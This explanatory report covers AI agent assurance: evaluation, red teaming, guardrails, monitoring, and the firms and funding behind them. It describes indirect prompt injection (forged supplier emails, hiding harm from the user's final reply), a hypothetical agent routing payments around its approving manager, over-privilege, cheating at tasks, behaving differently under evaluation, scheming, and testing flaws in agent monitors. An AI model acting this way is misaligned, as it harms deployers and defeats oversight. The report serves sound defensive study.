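# AI agent safety companies and the independent assurance of deployed AI

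## What does it mean to assure an AI agent in use?

An AI agent is a model with access to tools, such as a web browser, a code shell or a payment system, which takes a series of actions towards a goal with limited human direction. Whereas a chatbot stops after producing an answer, an agent uses the result of each action to choose the next, in a loop that may run for minutes or days. *Best Practice*, a guide for outside testers by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), defines agents similarly. It also defines a scaffold as the software that manages the model's calls, tools and context, and a sandbox as an isolated environment in which an agent can run without affecting anything outside.

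Companies now give agents work in which a wrong action costs money or exposes data, and an industry has grown up to test, guard, monitor and certify those agents. Its customers want assurance, meaning evidence and reasoning, given to someone who relies on a system, that the system meets stated safety or security claims.

Suppose a manufacturer runs a purchasing agent that reads supplier emails, matches invoices against orders, and can make payments from the company's account. The agent pays out 40,000 euros that the company did not owe. The payment could have at least four quite different causes.

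- Error. A supplier sent the same invoice twice, and the agent took the reminder for a new bill.
- Misuse by its user. An employee told the agent to pay a firm that he secretly owns, in instalments small enough to stay under the approval limit.
- Hostile instructions in what it reads. An attacker posing as a supplier wrote in an email that the bank details had changed and that the agent should update the record and pay at once. This is indirect prompt injection: the instructions arrive in material the agent reads, and not in its user's request.
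- Pursuit of a goal nobody set. The manufacturer asked for fewer late deliveries. Suppliers ship sooner when they have their money, so the agent began to pay ahead of contract and to route payments around the manager whose approvals slowed it down.

The bank statement looks the same in each case, but the remedies differ widely. Testing the agent on a batch of ordinary invoices with known answers gives a fair idea of how often it errs, but doesn't measure the risk from the dishonest employee. To reduce that risk, the manufacturer needs limits on who may instruct the agent and a second signature on new payees. Testing for injection requires testers who keep changing their attack, as real attackers would. The unwanted goal may show only in the logs of long runs, because each early payment looks defensible on its own.

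These failures overlap somewhat (an injection works because the model mistakes data for a command, which is itself a kind of error), and others divide them differently. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the leading AI companies, groups unreliable performance and pursuit of the wrong goal under "unintended behaviour". It treats intentional misuse separately and counts the hijacking of a system as a security matter. For agents it seems better to keep error and wrong goals apart, because a more capable model will probably misread fewer invoices, but nobody can assume that its goals will improve at the same rate.

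### Why a test of the model does not settle the question

A frontier developer, one of the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, built the model inside the manufacturer's agent and tested it before release. There are good reasons to think that a good result in those tests does not carry over to whatever customers build with the model.

*Boiling the Frog* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work over many turns, distinguishes agent safety from model safety. Tests of model safety assess the responses a model generates, usually in an inert environment where it cannot alter a file, change a permission or update a record. An agent's safety depends on the model, its environment, and the harness that connects the two (roughly what others call the scaffold). The purchasing agent's harness includes its standing instructions, its list of tools, its memory of earlier emails,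 and any approval step. If the manufacturer changes any of these, the resulting system is untested.

*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a test of the same models with and without executable tools in a simulated financial-transaction setting, which is close to the manufacturer's case. Prompts, policies and decoding settings stayed fixed, and adding tools substantially changed how safely the models behaved. The paper also splits risk into speech, attempt and effect. For the purchasing agent, these would be what it writes about a forbidden payment, whether it issues the payment command, and whether money leaves the account. A guardrail, which is software outside the model that can block a tool call, may stop all the losses while the agent keeps attempting forbidden payments. Anyone who counts only lost money will then think the agent is safe,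 but a misconfigured guardrail could let those payments through. The experiment covers one domain in a constrained simulation, so it doesn't show how much tools would change safety elsewhere.

*Mind the GAP* (2026), a benchmark that compares what models say with what they do, provides broader evidence of this. It tested six frontier models in six regulated domains under three system prompts (the standing instructions written by whoever sets up the agent). Some models refused a harmful request in text but still attempted the forbidden tool call. This happened in 219 cases even under prompts that reinforced safety, which shows that the divergence occurs but not how often. More important for a buyer, the wording of the system prompt shifted tool-call safety by between 21 and 57 percentage points, depending on the model. Because the manufacturer writes its own system prompt, a result published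 by the developer under a different prompt could greatly overstate or understate the safety of the agent in the purchasing department.

Permissions are the next variable. *FORTIS* (2026) measures over-privilege, which is the use of more authority than a task needs. On one of its tasks, fail rates ran from 45.2 to 66.6 per cent across model families, and more capable models did not consistently do better. Models stayed within bounds mainly where the request made the required level of authority nearly explicit. The benchmark was built to provoke over-reach, so it does not predict how often an agent will over-reach in an ordinary office. Even at much lower rates, though, the limits on an agent's authority cannot depend on how the model reads its instructions. If the purchasing agent may spend at most 5,000 euros unsupervised, the payment system has to enforce that limit, because an instruction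 in the prompt is not enough.

The model itself may also change from one month to the next as developers replace versions. Even without a new version, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns, different providers may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities because they compress it differently or allow a different context length. Brundage and colleagues expect that an audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. They want findings to carry explicit conditions of validity and to lapse when those conditions no longer hold. They use the term "abstraction error" for the wrong conclusion that results from judging the whole by a part, such as a component tested in isolation.

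Model testing is still useful because an improvement in the model reaches every product built on it, whereas a test of the purchasing agent covers only that agent, and only until its configuration changes. The manufacturer also has no practical way to look inside the model for tendencies that its own trials don't trigger. Brundage and colleagues say that an audit of a company building on a frontier model would be fully credible only if the underlying model or system had also been audited. The two kinds of assurance therefore depend on each other, and anyone making a claim about the purchasing agent should state which kind it rests on.

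Even a test of the complete agent may not show how it will behave in use. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, models may behave differently when cues in the input suggest an evaluation, even if nothing in their output mentions it. Running the trial in a sandbox makes it safe, but also leaves out some of the dangers the agent would face in a real inbox.

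### Evaluation, red teaming, audit, certification

People in this market use several words for checking a system, and a salesman may use them interchangeably. They mean different things.

An evaluation measures something, such as how many of 500 invoices the purchasing agent pays correctly. Verification is narrower and checks whether a specific claim is true, for instance that the agent cannot add a payee without approval. Brundage and colleagues use "assessment" to cover both.

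Red teaming means trying to make the system fail or do harm. Testers write poisoned emails, for example, and often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that made the agent do what the attacker wanted. A low rate means that these testers mostly failed with the methods and time they had, but it is weak evidence that a more patient attacker would fail too.

An audit checks a company's claims, systems and practices against a standard, with access to non-public information. An auditor of the purchasing agent would read payment logs, find out who can edit the system prompt, and check whether the version now in use is the one that passed the red-team exercise. Certification is a formal statement, generally made after an audit or a set of tests, that a system or organisation met a named standard. It is the easiest of these results to share with a customer but gives the least detail,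 so its value depends almost entirely on the standard and how compliance was checked.

Researchers disagree about how "audit" and "assurance" relate. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, borrow their distinction from business accounting, in which an audit reviews a firm's statements and records while assurance also examines the processes that produced them. In their view, an AI audit examines outcomes, mostly after deployment, and is punitive. Assurance also examines process, covers the system's whole life, and involves working with the people responsible for the system to improve it. They acknowledge that other researchers use "audit" for much the same thing. Brundage and colleagues, for example, include governance records, staff interviews and continuous monitoring in their audits, and use "assurance" to mean the confidence that an audit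 yields.

From here on, "audit" has the broad sense used by Brundage and colleagues, which can cover processes as well as results. "Assurance" is broader still, as it is for Kim and colleagues, and includes everything that gives the relying person grounds for trust, such as audits, evaluations, red-team results and monitoring data.

It also matters who does the checking. In a first-party assessment, a company examines its own system. In a second-party assessment, the examiner is a customer or partner with a direct stake in the result. In a third-party assessment, it is an outsider. Kim and colleagues ask only that third-party assessors be external to the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, which, read literally, would include a separate department of the same company. From here on, "third party" has the stricter meaning of an organisation that neither built nor operates what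 it tests. The label also depends on what is being tested. When the manufacturer tests a model before buying access to it, that is a second-party test of the model, but when it tests its finished purchasing agent, that is a first-party test. The label "third-party" doesn't indicate how much the tester could see or who paid for the test, both of which affect how far anyone should believe the result.

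No settled procedure combines these activities for agents. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science limits its guide to automated tests of models. The guide excludes red teaming, and it also excludes agentic evaluation because that raises further problems of reliability, scaffold design and sandbox configuration. Experts including Sayash Kapoor of the University of California, Berkeley, say there is not yet a standard process for testing the safety of agents acting in the real world, according to 24-ore's *Qendra amerikane e sigurisë së inteligjencës artificiale do të raportojë*, an Albanian summary of an Associated Press story.

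### Who takes part

Frontier developers come first in the chain. One of them, OpenAI, trains models, tests them before release, and reports the results in a system card, the document that accompanies a new model. Deployers use agents in their own business or product, as the manufacturer does. The boundary can blur, since Brundage and colleagues count a company as a developer if it significantly extends a model's capabilities, for example by adding tool use. Kim and colleagues tried their method on two real deployers, a large private firm with a tool that tags business documents and a public agency with a tool for allocating housing assistance. Both systems are much simpler than an agent that can spend money, so the trials only modestly support using the method on agents.

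Kim and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, are one of the university groups that develop and publish methods. METR, one of the non-profit evaluators, tests what frontier models can do on their own. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science refers testers to METR's example protocol for evaluating agents.

Governments run their own institutes. The American one, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was once called the US AI Safety Institute, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*, and then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Since the autumn of 2026 it has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name fits a presidential order, described in Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*,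 that federal agencies say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists the centre's tasks, which include voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security, such as cyberattack and chemical weapons. Those tests don't address questions such as whether one manufacturer's agent pays the right supplier.

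CAISSI is also small. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story from November. The story also says that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, although the NIST news list from the same month includes a CAISSI document on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation. In July, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* noted that the developers' system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American one.

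Agent safety companies work with both model developers and the businesses that deploy agents. Irregular, for example, evaluated the cybersecurity capabilities of OpenAI's GPT-5 and published an account of the work in August 2025. Other firms sell to deployers, and a manufacturer worried about its purchasing agent would most likely turn to one of them.

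## What do agent safety companies sell, and who buys it?

Agent safety companies have two groups of customers. A few frontier developers buy tests of their unreleased models. Deployers, such as the manufacturer with the purchasing agent, buy attacks on their own agents, guardrails that block bad actions, and monitoring that records what the agents did. Gray Swan, a company in Pittsburgh, sells to both groups. It builds its products for deployers partly from the attacks it collects while testing the developers' models.

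### Tests for frontier developers

Matt Fredrikson and Zico Kolter, professors at Carnegie Mellon University, founded Gray Swan in 2023. That year they found that adding a string of random characters to a request could get it past the safety filters of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. OpenAI became the company's first customer less than a month after it started, according to a translated Forbes article, *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*. OpenAI used Gray Swan's technology to try to get its o1 models to produce violent content and malicious code. The article also lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and ByteDance as customers.

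Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* describes what a developer gets, but doesn't give prices. An automated attacker, itself a language model, measures how much effort it takes to make the developer's model break its rules, and compares the result with those for earlier versions and rival models. Hand-picked human attackers supply reproducible transcripts, judgments of how severe each failure is, and the raw data from their attempts. In one set of results published by VentureBeat, Gray Swan's automated attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63.0 per cent with a hundred.

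The developer's engineers can use the failures as training data or to adjust guardrails. The developer can also cite the findings in its system card, and Gray Swan advertises them as fit for that purpose. A tester that sells both uses in one package has conflicting incentives, because engineers learn most from a harsh test, but a company about to launch a product would rather cite a reassuring one.

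Irregular does similar work on cybersecurity. It simulates attacks to learn what a model could do for a hacker and how well the model withstands being hacked. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all hired it, according to Holmes's *Why It Pays to Hack OpenAI and Anthropic Models*. In September 2025, Irregular (2025) described its annual revenue only as "millions". With so few large customers, that suggests contracts worth a few hundred thousand to a few million dollars a year, though this range is a rough inference, not a published price.

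### The crowd behind Gray Swan's products

Many of Gray Swan's attacks come from Arena, a platform where people compete to break AI models for prize money. Developers can commission a challenge aimed at one model or one kind of risk. Forbes reported about 15,000 participants in the spring of 2026, and Gray Swan's *Test Safety at Scale* now lists more than 23,000.

This labour is cheap by the standards of the security industry. Since September 2024, Gray Swan has run 19 challenges with 8.5 million conversations and paid a little over $1 million in prizes, according to the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, its public record of test results. That is roughly 12 cents a conversation, excluding staff and computing costs. One participant, a security engineer at a games company, entered more than 1,000 challenges in nearly a year and earned $10,000, according to Forbes.

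Gray Swan then uses the same attacks to train Shade, an automated attacker, and Cygnal, a guardrail that checks a model's inputs, outputs and tool calls. Developers therefore pay for testing that also helps supply training data for the products Gray Swan sells to other customers. A rival could copy the software more easily than it could assemble a similar crowd.

When it announced a $40 million funding round in May 2026, Gray Swan (2026) said that it had over 20 customers and that 11 recent system cards cited it. That customer count includes both frontier developers and other businesses, although Forbes gives 20 as the number of large business clients. If the company's version is right and includes all six developers that Forbes lists, perhaps fifteen of the customers are deployers. Forbes also reports that the leading AI developers provide most of Gray Swan's revenue. So in mid-2026 the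 company was still mainly a supplier to frontier developers, with a smaller business among deployers that it hoped to expand.

Forbes repeats the figure of 11 system cards but names only two of the models, GPT-5 and Mythos, so Gray Swan's own claim is the only support for the total. Even if the total is accurate, one developer that releases models often could account for several of the citations. Developers decide what goes into their system cards, so a citation shows that the developer used Gray Swan's tests and thought the results worth reporting, but not that the model did well or that Gray Swan saw everything it needed to.

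### What deployers buy

Gray Swan sells red teaming to deployers largely as software. Its software, Shade, attacks the customer's own agent, and attacks it again whenever the customer changes the model, prompt or policy. The customer gets a list of weaknesses and can fix them, restrict the agent or postpone the launch.

Snowflake, a data software company, uses Gray Swan's software on two agents it sells to its customers, one for programming and one for general work. Forbes describes a scenario in which a hostile instruction hidden in an outside website or tool could lead the agent to email confidential earnings figures to an attacker. Snowflake has also built Gray Swan's runtime protection into its platform, so other businesses can use it where they already keep their data.

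Younger firms mostly sell runtime safeguards to large businesses rather than to frontier developers. NeuralTrust, a Barcelona company, offers a gateway that every model and tool call must pass through, an engine that detects and stops threats, and a tool that finds all the agents in a company. The agent-finding tool may be the easiest to sell. Dina (2026) explains in *NeuralTrust raises $20M to secure enterprise AI agents* that most security teams cannot say how many agents their company runs or what each may do. NeuralTrust (2026) names Air Europa, Iberia, Abanca and Banc Sabadell among its customers, and says that 92 per cent of its customers have annual revenues above $1 billion.

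AIR sells what it calls an inline firewall, which vets the plug-ins that agents load and tries to block hostile instructions before an agent reads them. A profile of AIR on the business site Under30CEO, which reads much like marketing, lists investors but no customers. Rein Security's product runs alongside an agent, learns its normal behaviour and monitors everything from the user's prompts to database access, according to *Rein Security raises $25M to rein in insecure AI agents* (Wheatley, 2026). *Neo exits stealth with $100M from a16z and Bessemer* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo, another new company, sells a "control layer" for software with agents in it.

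Monitoring overlaps with these products, since software that can block an action must first observe it. Monitoring is also useful on its own because it keeps a record. After the manufacturer's agent has wrongly paid out 40,000 euros, a log of what it read and did may be the only way to find out whether it misread an invoice or acted on a forged email.

Prices are easiest to find for monitoring. LangWatch, which sells a monitoring tool, charges 29 euros a month for each core user, plus 5 euros for every 100,000 events after the first 200,000. A manufacturer with five such users and 2.2 million events a month would pay 245 euros. Waxell, whose product adds spending limits and a kill switch, charges $19 a month for each extra user on its middle plans. Both negotiate separately with large companies. Charging by user and event ties the bill to activity rather than risk, so an event in which an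 agent looks up an address costs the same as one in which it pays out 40,000 euros.

### Why they buy

One of the two main explanations sellers offer is that companies deploying agents are exposed to risk. Trent AI (2026), a start-up whose software looks for weaknesses in agents and repairs them, quotes a Deloitte report in which 74 per cent of companies planned to deploy agents within two years, while 21 per cent had a mature model for governing them. That gap is consistent with demand for safety products, but a company without a governance model could also write rules, cut permissions or delay the project, none of which requires a new supplier. Under30CEO says most small companies don't yet need dedicated tools, and advises them to start by listing their agents and the credentials each one holds.

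The other explanation is that customers want to deploy AI sooner. When Rob Jenks joined Gray Swan as chief strategy officer, he said in the company's announcement that he had seen too many businesses stall AI projects because they couldn't secure them with confidence. On this explanation, a customer would buy the product to get approval from its own board or security department. This seems plausible, but it means a product can satisfy its buyer by getting an agent launched, whether or not it prevents much harm afterwards.

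Statements from buyers would be better evidence, and Snowflake has provided some. Anupam Datta, a senior researcher there, told Forbes that Gray Swan can protect against very subtle attacks. However, Snowflake's venture fund invested in Gray Swan's May round, and Snowflake distributes Gray Swan's software. Similarly, Banc Sabadell is both a customer of NeuralTrust and an investor in it. A customer that invests has probably examined the product closely, but it also profits if others buy it.

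Some reasons for buying have little to do with how well a safeguard works. Dina thinks NeuralTrust's stronger selling point is that it gives European banks and governments a supplier that isn't American. NeuralTrust also reaches large companies through the consultancy KPMG, whose recommendation may sway a cautious buyer more than any attack success rate.

### What the funding rounds show

Investors have put money into this market quickly. The six 2026 funding rounds in the table total $248 million, about 25 times what the American government's centre for testing AI receives in a year. The comparison is loose, because companies spend a funding round over several years and use much of it for sales.

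| Company | Round | Date | Main investors | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular | $80 million | September 2025 | Sequoia, Redpoint | Irregular |
| Trent AI | $13 million seed | April 2026 | LocalGlobe, Cambridge Innovation Capital | Trent AI |
| Gray Swan | $40 million Series A | May 2026 | Wing, Madrona | Gray Swan |
| NeuralTrust | $20 million seed | June 2026 | Alstin Capital | NeuralTrust |
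| Neo | $100 million | July 2026 | Andreessen Horowitz, Bessemer | Constantin |
| AIR | $50 million | about August 2026 | Sequoia, Greenoaks | Under30CEO |
| Rein Security | $25 million Series A | October 2026 | Glilot, Sienna and others | Wheatley |

A seed round is a company's first substantial outside investment, and a Series A generally follows once the company has a product and some customers. Forbes reported that Gray Swan's round valued it at $200 million. Rein Security has raised $35 million in total.

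These sums are good evidence that experienced investors expect deployers to spend heavily on agent safety, but weaker evidence that deployers already do. AIR's founders started the company in February 2026 and announced $50 million in funding six months later, so its investors were presumably relying on the founders' background in military cyber operations rather than a sales record. NeuralTrust had about twenty employees and had formally existed for a year and a half when it raised its money, according to El Periódico's *La 'startup' de ciberseguridad NeuralTrust cierra una primera ronda de inversión* (2026). In the Spanish version of its announcement, NeuralTrust (2026) says that in the first quarter of 2026 it doubled the annual recurring revenue of all of 2025, but it gives no base figure, so the increase could be small in absolute terms.

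Sequoia and Swish Ventures backed both Irregular and AIR, so two of the seven rows partly reflect the same investors' view of the market and are not independent evidence of investor confidence. Funding also creates demand, in addition to reflecting it. Gray Swan, for example, listed sales and marketing first among the uses of its new money.

Funding is a poor guide to whether the products work, mainly because buyers can't easily tell. If the manufacturer installs a guardrail and sees no fraudulent payments for a year, the guardrail may have stopped every attack, or nobody may have attacked. NeuralTrust says that about 1.2 per cent of the agent interactions it inspects are malicious and that it blocks them as they happen. That figure leaves out any attacks its software missed, and may include harmless requests it mistook for attacks. A company could therefore sell well and reward its investors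 for years with a mediocre safeguard.

### Companies, public benefit companies and non-profits

An ordinary company can raise money by selling shares and owes its owners a return. A public benefit corporation (PBC) can also sell shares, but its charter commits it to a public purpose, which its directors must weigh against the owners' financial interests. A non-profit has no owners to pay and depends on donations, grants and fees.

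Apollo Research has changed from a non-profit to a PBC. It began by evaluating models for deceptive behaviour, especially scheming, in which a model pursues its own goals while appearing to follow its developer's. At first it operated under a fiscal sponsor, an organisation that lends a project its charitable status. In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced the change, explaining that demand for its evaluations was growing and a non-profit would struggle to meet it at scale. It raised a seed round led by the investment firm 50Y, set up a separate product team, and bought the intellectual property it needed from the non-profit at a price set by an outside valuer. Philanthropy will continue to cover part of the cost of its governance and of some of its research.

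Apollo also reserved board seats for "mission directors", who must be independent of the company and its funders and are allowed to put its mission first. They hold one of three seats now and will hold two of six if the board grows. The announcement mentions no veto, so the other directors could apparently outvote them.

Apollo Research introduced its commercial product, Watcher, in February 2026 in *Apollo x Tailscale* (2026). Watcher runs alongside a coding agent, scores each action, blocks dangerous ones and keeps a searchable history. According to Apollo's *Watcher is now self-serve*, it works with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The standard version is free, and customers who want to host Watcher themselves must ask for terms. In *Reducing the risk of misaligned AI*, Apollo claims that Watcher monitors trillions of tokens (the small units of text that models process) every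 month for growing software firms and multinationals, which it doesn't name. Because Watcher has a free version, that figure measures how much it is used but doesn't show how much revenue it earns.

In *The case for AGI safety products*, Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, argues that some products can be profitable and also make the most advanced AI safer, provided that improving the product for customers also improves safety at the frontier. Watcher's customers mostly want an agent that doesn't leak passwords or delete their files, and they can see such accidents far more easily than scheming. If the same monitor catches both, sales will fund Apollo's original mission. If catching scheming needs different tools, the product team will gradually shift towards ordinary accidents in response to customers' requests, and Apollo will need other funding for its research.

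Luthien, a smaller organisation that also works on coding agents, made the same change for more practical reasons. It says that grants arrive too slowly to keep up with the market, and that the start-up programme it had joined accepts only for-profit companies.

FAR.AI is a research non-profit in California that also sells some consulting. In *We are committed to transparency*, it promises to charge commercial developers market rates where practical, so that donors don't subsidise them, and to take no more than 10 per cent of its total revenue from these developers. It keeps the right to publish insights that don't reveal confidential information, and says it has turned down contracts that restricted this. But confidentiality agreements often stop it from discussing its tests of unreleased models.

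The cap probably does more than the legal form to protect FAR.AI from depending on the developers it tests. Gray Swan gets most of its revenue from such developers. But the cap also limits how much testing FAR.AI can sell. To accept $1 million of work from commercial developers, it must bring in at least $9 million from elsewhere. A market made up only of organisations like this would have few conflicts of interest, but it would also have far too few testers unless donors gave much more.

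### Selling the test and the remedy

Gray Swan markets Shade and Cygnal as a pair. Shade looks for weaknesses before launch, and Cygnal guards against them in use. Gray Swan's *Find AI Failures Before They Find You* describes this as "closing the loop between testing and protection". This helps the customer because the people who found a weakness know it best, can block it quickly, and can run the same attack again to check whether the block works.

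Selling both tests and guardrails also gives a company reasons to prefer some findings over others. Suppose that Shade, Gray Swan's testing tool, tricks the manufacturer's agent into paying a false supplier. The most reliable remedy may be a limit inside the payment system, but Gray Swan would earn money only if the manufacturer subscribed to its guardrail, Cygnal. The same incentive affects what a company tests for. A guardrail can plausibly catch a hostile email, so a test that finds hostile emails leads naturally to a sale. A guardrail against an employee who pays a firm he owns in small instalments is much harder to sell, so the company has less reason to test for that.

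Alarming test results help to sell the guardrail, but once the customer has bought it, the seller would like the next test to come out well. Even a scrupulous company faces a technical problem, because Arena's attacks train both Shade and Cygnal. If the attack success rate is low after the customer installs Cygnal, that may partly be because Cygnal recognises the kinds of attack Shade has learned to make. An attacker who works differently might do better than Shade. The manufacturer could deal with much of this by having a different firm run the second test.

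Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* ranks frontier models from many developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, which are all on Forbes' list of Gray Swan's customers. The rankings show no simple favouritism. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places on a test of how often agents cheat at tasks, but xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9 per cent of runs and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. Nvidia, which worked with Gray Swan on 12 new benchmarks, had the model most vulnerable to prompt injection, at 94.3 per cent.

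In December 2026 Gray Swan added prompt injection results for Cygnet, its own version of that Nvidia model. Gray Swan has a good reason to keep its test items private, since developers could otherwise train on them. But it also made Cygnet, so readers have to trust that nobody there trained it on the test. Publishing Cygnet's score is also a form of advertising, because Gray Swan sells safety training to makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

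A non-profit can publish a security ranking without selling a fix for the weaknesses it finds. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared four models by what it would cost an attacker to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, and found that the cost varied more than a hundredfold. It covers far fewer models than Gray Swan's 78 reports, perhaps partly because a company with products to sell can treat public testing as a marketing expense.

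Apollo's position is more awkward in one respect, because it looks for flaws in monitors that compete with its own and could use what it learns to improve its product. Its monitor, Watcher, works with Claude Code and Codex. In 2026 Apollo tested Anthropic's auto mode, which does much the same job by deciding whether Claude Code's next action may go ahead, and then OpenAI's equivalent for Codex. Apollo and OpenAI are now working to reduce the vulnerabilities it found in the Codex monitor. Apollo has a separate product team, which should help keep the two kinds of work apart, and says it is moving from attacking monitors from outside to embedding its evaluators with developers. That would give the evaluators a fuller view of the developers' monitoring and make it more important to keep what they learn away from the people who build Watcher.

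## How are agents tested for resistance to hostile instructions?

Claims about an agent's security in sales brochures, public rankings and system cards usually rest on an attack success rate. That rate depends heavily on who attacked, how often, and what the testers counted. Two competitions on Gray Swan's Arena platform illustrate this well because the organisers published their rules and counts along with the percentages.

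### From a scenario to a percentage

To set up a test scenario, testers give the agent a role, some tools and an ordinary task, and decide which of its inputs the attacker will control. For the manufacturer's purchasing agent, the task might be to process the morning's supplier emails, and the attacker might control the text of one email. The attacker can't change the system prompt, because a real outsider couldn't.

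The testers then define the forbidden outcome precisely enough to leave little room for argument. They might specify "the agent sends money to this account" rather than "the agent behaves unsafely", which is too vague. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which a user asks an assistant to look for urgent emails. The attacker controls a marketing email in the inbox. The attack succeeds if the assistant marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary.

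The attacker, who may be a person or a program, now writes a text. The testers' software puts it in the agreed place and the agent carries on with its task. The attacker sees what the agent did and can try something else. The agent's tools are simulated or run in a sandbox, so no real money moves.

Testers must then decide whether the attempt worked. If the forbidden action is a specific tool call, such as a payment to a named account, a simple program can check whether the agent made it. Judging whether the agent misled its user requires reading what the agent wrote, and with hundreds of thousands of attempts, testers usually have another language model do this.

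The testers then divide successes by attempts to get the attack success rate, but they can count attempts in more than one way. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, entrants tried as many texts as they liked and submitted only the promising ones for judging. They made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 of them, and succeeded 8,648 times, which is 3.2 per cent of attempts or 12.8 per cent of submissions. Dziemian and colleagues divide by attempts, so a working attack that nobody submitted counts as a failure.

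### The agent red-teaming challenge of 2025

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models from 8 March to 6 April 2025. The UK AI Security Institute was the main sponsor, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers contributed to the $171,800 prize fund. Entrants didn't know which model they were attacking, and some of the models had not yet been released.

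The organisers wrote 44 scenarios and released them in four weekly waves. In each, the attacker tried to make the agent leak confidential information, adopt a goal that conflicted with its instructions, produce prohibited content or take a prohibited action. One agent was a medical clerk with access to the records of 100 patients, and the attacker wanted somebody else's file. Another sold insulin, whose price the law capped at $35 a vial, and the attacker had to get it to sell at least 1,250 vials at $350 or more each. In some scenarios the attacker was the agent's user, while in others the attacker planted instructions in material the agent read, such as a log file.

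Automated judges gave the first verdict. Entrants could appeal, and staff of the British institute reviewed the appeals by hand. In about 1.8 million attempts the entrants succeeded some 62,000 times, or 3.5 per cent. Gray Swan (2025) published the rates for each model:

| Developer | Attack success rates |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning 1.47%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 1.61%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.85%, Claude 3.5 Haiku 2.44% |
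| OpenAI | GPT-4o 2.41%, o3 2.50%, o1 2.56%, GPT-4.5 2.58%, o3-mini 4.23%, o3-mini-high 4.75% |
| Cohere | Command R 3.72% |
| xAI | Grok 2 4.15% |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 405B 5.89%, Llama 3.3 70B 6.49% |
| Mistral | Pixtral Large 6.23% |
| Unnamed | Seven models, 2.99% to 4.64% |

Gray Swan left seven models unnamed because their developers asked it to. Google DeepMind and Amazon both had models in the challenge but neither company is named, so their models must be among the seven. A ranking is less useful to buyers if developers can have their names removed, although in this case the unnamed models all ranked in the middle.

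The overall success rate of one attempt in 29 makes the agents look safer than they were, because entrants repeatedly broke every model in every scenario. The top five tied on 924 "unique breaks", so Gray Swan ranked them by speed. If a unique break means one scenario on one model, the highest possible score was 22 × 44 = 968, and each of the five had beaten about 95 per cent of the combinations within a month. An attacker with their skill and patience could therefore expect to break almost any model in almost any scenario.

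Zou and colleagues then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and replayed them on 19 models, including two that hadn't been in the challenge. With one attack per scenario, models broke their rules in 20 to 60 per cent of scenarios. With ten attacks per scenario, most models broke their rules in close to 100 per cent. These figures are far higher than those in the table because the replay used only attacks that had already succeeded.

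Attackers succeeded far more often when they hid instructions in material the agent read (27.1 per cent on average) than when they addressed the agent directly (5.7 per cent). For prohibited actions the gap was wider, at 36.8 against 4.2 per cent. This suggests the manufacturer should worry more about a forged supplier email than about an employee trying to persuade the agent directly, though the two averages come from different scenarios. Zou and colleagues must have calculated these averages differently from the rates in the table, because their figure for both kinds of attack together is 12.7 per cent, not 3.5, so the averages are useful only for comparing the two kinds.

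Larger and more capable models were not consistently safer. Zou and colleagues warn that o3 was added late, which may have inflated its attack success rate, presumably because entrants had already refined their attacks on other models.

### The indirect prompt injection competition

Late in 2025 Gray Swan ran a competition in which every attack had to arrive in material the agent read. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 by attacking 13 models. The UK AI Security Institute and several frontier developers sponsored the competition. Anthropic proposed it, Meta helped develop the scenarios, and the British and American government institutes commented on the scoring. Gray Swan wrote the paper about it with co-authors from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and both institutes.

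An attack generally counted as successful only if the agent did the harmful thing and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. Dziemian and colleagues added the second condition because most users read the final reply and not the long log of tool calls behind it. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved agents with specialised tools (for shopping, health care or finance, for example), 15 coding agents, and 8 agents that operate a computer through its screen. The published rates leave out four scenarios that served as a pilot.

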